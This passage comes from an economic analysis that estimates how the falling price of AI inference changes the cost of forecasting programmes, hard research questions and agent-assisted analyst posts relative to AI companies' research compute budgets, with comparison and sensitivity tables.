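Any estimate for next year depends on how prices change. In an earlier study, Epoch AI tracked how much customers had to pay per token for a model that reached a given benchmark score. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops were recent, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

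Newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer, so a lower price per token doesn't necessarily make the answer cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market. It then estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, counting only models that offered a higher score or a lower cost than earlier ones.

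The cost fell about 5-fold a year for science questions and 12-fold for competition mathematics. For software engineering, the closest of the three to agent work, the estimate was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is much less sure that tasks are getting cheaper. He estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and tracked the list price per token for a given level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the fall came in two months of 2025 when new models entered the market, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

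One version of Zhu's index of the price per completed task fell and two rose, but the margin of error for each included zero change. He withdrew the per-task result he had reported in the paper's first version. His data contain only one measurement of how many tokens each model needs, from summer 2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch identifies as the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. His data are therefore too limited to show whether the cost of a task has stopped falling.

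The two studies also describe different buyers. Zhu's main index covers all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow a buyer who always switches to the best deal. An organisation that runs thousands of forecasts has good reason to switch, so the second approach is more useful to it. Yet Zhu found that the price per token of the cheapest capable models fell by only 37% to 57% a year, which would fit a slowdown in 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, Epoch's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

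The next table applies each estimate to the $10 million programme of hard questions.

| Assumption about the next year | Cost of the programme a year later |
|---|---|
| Fixed performance, Epoch AI's rate | $0.8 million |
| Fixed benchmark score, Gundlach and colleagues' range | $1–2 million |
| Fixed capability per token, Zhu's rate | $6 million |
| No change, as in early 2026 in Zhu's index | $10 million |
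| Always the best model, Gundlach and colleagues' range | $30–180 million |

The last row rises because Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. The best models are larger and reason for longer. If each calculation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many calculations, the best answer costs ten times as much. The range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. It also covers the period when developers introduced models that reason at length, which may have caused an unusually large jump.

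A buyer on a fixed budget may not fall far behind, though. Gundlach and colleagues linked roughly half of the progress on science questions to higher spending, but much less of the progress in coding and competition mathematics. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped AI's cost at a fraction of what a person would charge and found that the length of tasks AI can complete grew as fast as it did without the cap. But the long tasks that models complete may be unusually cheap, so the result may not apply to the hardest policy questions.

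*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can make inference about ten times cheaper by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. Part of the saving for analysts therefore comes out of the developer's research compute. The paper also uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure of about 3.2-fold a year for the fall in price among open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

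### Changing one assumption at a time

If we treat analysis as negligible below 1% of research compute, the threshold is $90 million a year using the 2025 projection and $250 million a year using the assumed 2026 budget. The table shows how far individual changes move each example towards those amounts.

| Change | Weekly forecasts | Hard questions | Analyst posts, $600 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 million | $10 million | $1.1 billion |
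| Developer's cost instead of API price | $0.4 million | $1.5 million | $160 million |
| Five checks of every run | $16 million | $60 million | some checks already included |
| Best model, one year later | $8–47 million | $30–180 million | $3.3–20 billion |
| Compute worth ten times as much elsewhere | $26 million | $100 million | $11 billion |

API prices are higher than the cost of providing the compute, so the second row applies Anthropic's ratio of about $150 in costs for every $1,000 in sales. At cost, 5,000 analyst posts at median use would take less than 1% of the 2026 budget. This lower figure applies only if the chips would otherwise be idle. When customers are waiting for compute, the API price is closer to the opportunity cost.

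Checking every run five times, with each check costing as much as the run, would multiply the total cost by six, but weekly forecasts and hard questions would still cost less than 1% of the AI research budget. Paying people to read the results would add to this. A million reports of the length assumed in the earlier reading example would take about 63,000 hours to read, which would cost $6.3 million at $100 an hour. In practice, people would read only summaries and a sample of the reports.

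Reopening old questions affects the cost more than checking each run. If the programme repeated all its research on the 1,000 hard questions every week, the cost would rise from $10 million to $520 million, or 2% of the 2026 budget. It could save most of this by reopening questions only when something important has happened.

The forecasting service could save in the same way. Ye and colleagues set the number of forecasts for a question in proportion to the square root of how long it stays open, up to a maximum of ten. They favour dates with a lot of news or a large move in the market price. If a question that stays open all year gets ten forecasts instead of 52, the service costs $500,000. However, they chose this schedule to test forecasters fairly, not to save money, and a real service wouldn't know in advance which days will bring the most news.

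A company that needs a reliable estimate of next year's chip sales can keep using a model that was good enough last year, and its costs will probably fall. A government negotiating with a rival that has the best model may feel that it needs the best one too, so its bill could grow much faster. But research budgets are also growing. OpenAI's spending on research and development rose about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. If a research budget grows at that rate and the cost of using the best model rises threefold a year, spending on analysis would rise only slightly as a share of the research budget. If the cost rises 18-fold, that share would grow about sevenfold in a year.

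If all 1,000 hard questions needed answers within a week, the $10 million would be 2% of OpenAI's spending on research compute for that week. If they needed answers within a day, it would be 15% of that day's spending. A real emergency would probably involve fewer questions. Running 50 questions 1,000 times each would cost $500,000, or 0.7% of one day's spending.

Faster service may also cost more. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider for each model, so their prices suit buyers who can accept slower service. More chips won't help meet some deadlines, because a run that needs another run's results has to wait for them.

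If compute becomes ten times as valuable in AI research, the opportunity cost of using it for analysis also rises tenfold. A given amount of analysis still uses the same share of chips, because the research compute becomes more valuable too. But the analysis has to bring ten times as much benefit. A $5 forecast has to bring at least $50 of benefit, the answer to a $10,000 question $100,000, and a year of one analyst post at median use $2.2 million.

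With the invented values in the earlier crowding-out model, a tenfold rise cuts a company's spending on analysis from $49 million to $4 million. The company would still pay for the weekly forecasts but could afford less than half of the hard-question programme.

Together, five checks per run and an 18-fold rise in the cost of the best model would bring the weekly forecasts to $281 million and the hard questions to about $1.1 billion. This is an extreme case, since few of the 10,000 routine forecasts need the best model and five checks. But even the smallest example could exceed 1% of the 2026 budget if an organisation insisted on the highest quality everywhere.

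### Where analysis stops being a rounding error

At the original prices, an organisation would need an enormous number of forecasts to reach 1% of research compute, but only a modest number of analyst posts.

| Type of analysis | Amount equal to 1% of $9 billion | Amount equal to 1% of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly forecasts at $5 each | 350,000 questions | 960,000 questions |
| Hard questions at $10,000 each | 9,000 a year | 25,000 a year |
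| Analyst posts at $600 a day | 410 posts | 1,140 posts |
| Analyst posts at $7,000 a day | 35 posts | 98 posts |
| Analyst posts at $23,000 a day | 11 posts | 30 posts |

Few organisations could think of 350,000 questions worth forecasting every week, let alone act on the answers. A whole government could more plausibly have nine thousand hard questions a year, though somebody would have to use the results. Large institutions commonly employ a few hundred analysts, and if each had as many agents as a typical AI researcher, their compute would be a noticeable part of an AI company's budget. Large simulations could also reach the threshold, since about ten of the $23.8 million simulations from the earlier example would cost 1% of the 2026 budget.

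The result depends most on how much agent time each analyst or question gets. Daily spending per post differs about 150-fold between the median researcher in June and the 90th percentile in October. Using API prices instead of the developer's cost changes the estimate about sevenfold, and using the $25 billion budget instead of the $9 billion one changes it less than threefold. For hard questions, splitting each question into one more layer of ten subquestions would raise the runs per question from 1,000 to about 10,000 and the programme's cost to $100 million.

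Nobody has measured how much agent time a good analyst can use productively. If analysts need only a tenth as much as the median OpenAI researcher used in August, because they have little code to write and test, 5,000 analyst posts would cost $110 million a year, or 0.4% of the 2026 research budget. If analysts could productively use as much as the top tenth of researchers by agent use did in October, those posts would need more compute than all of OpenAI's research.
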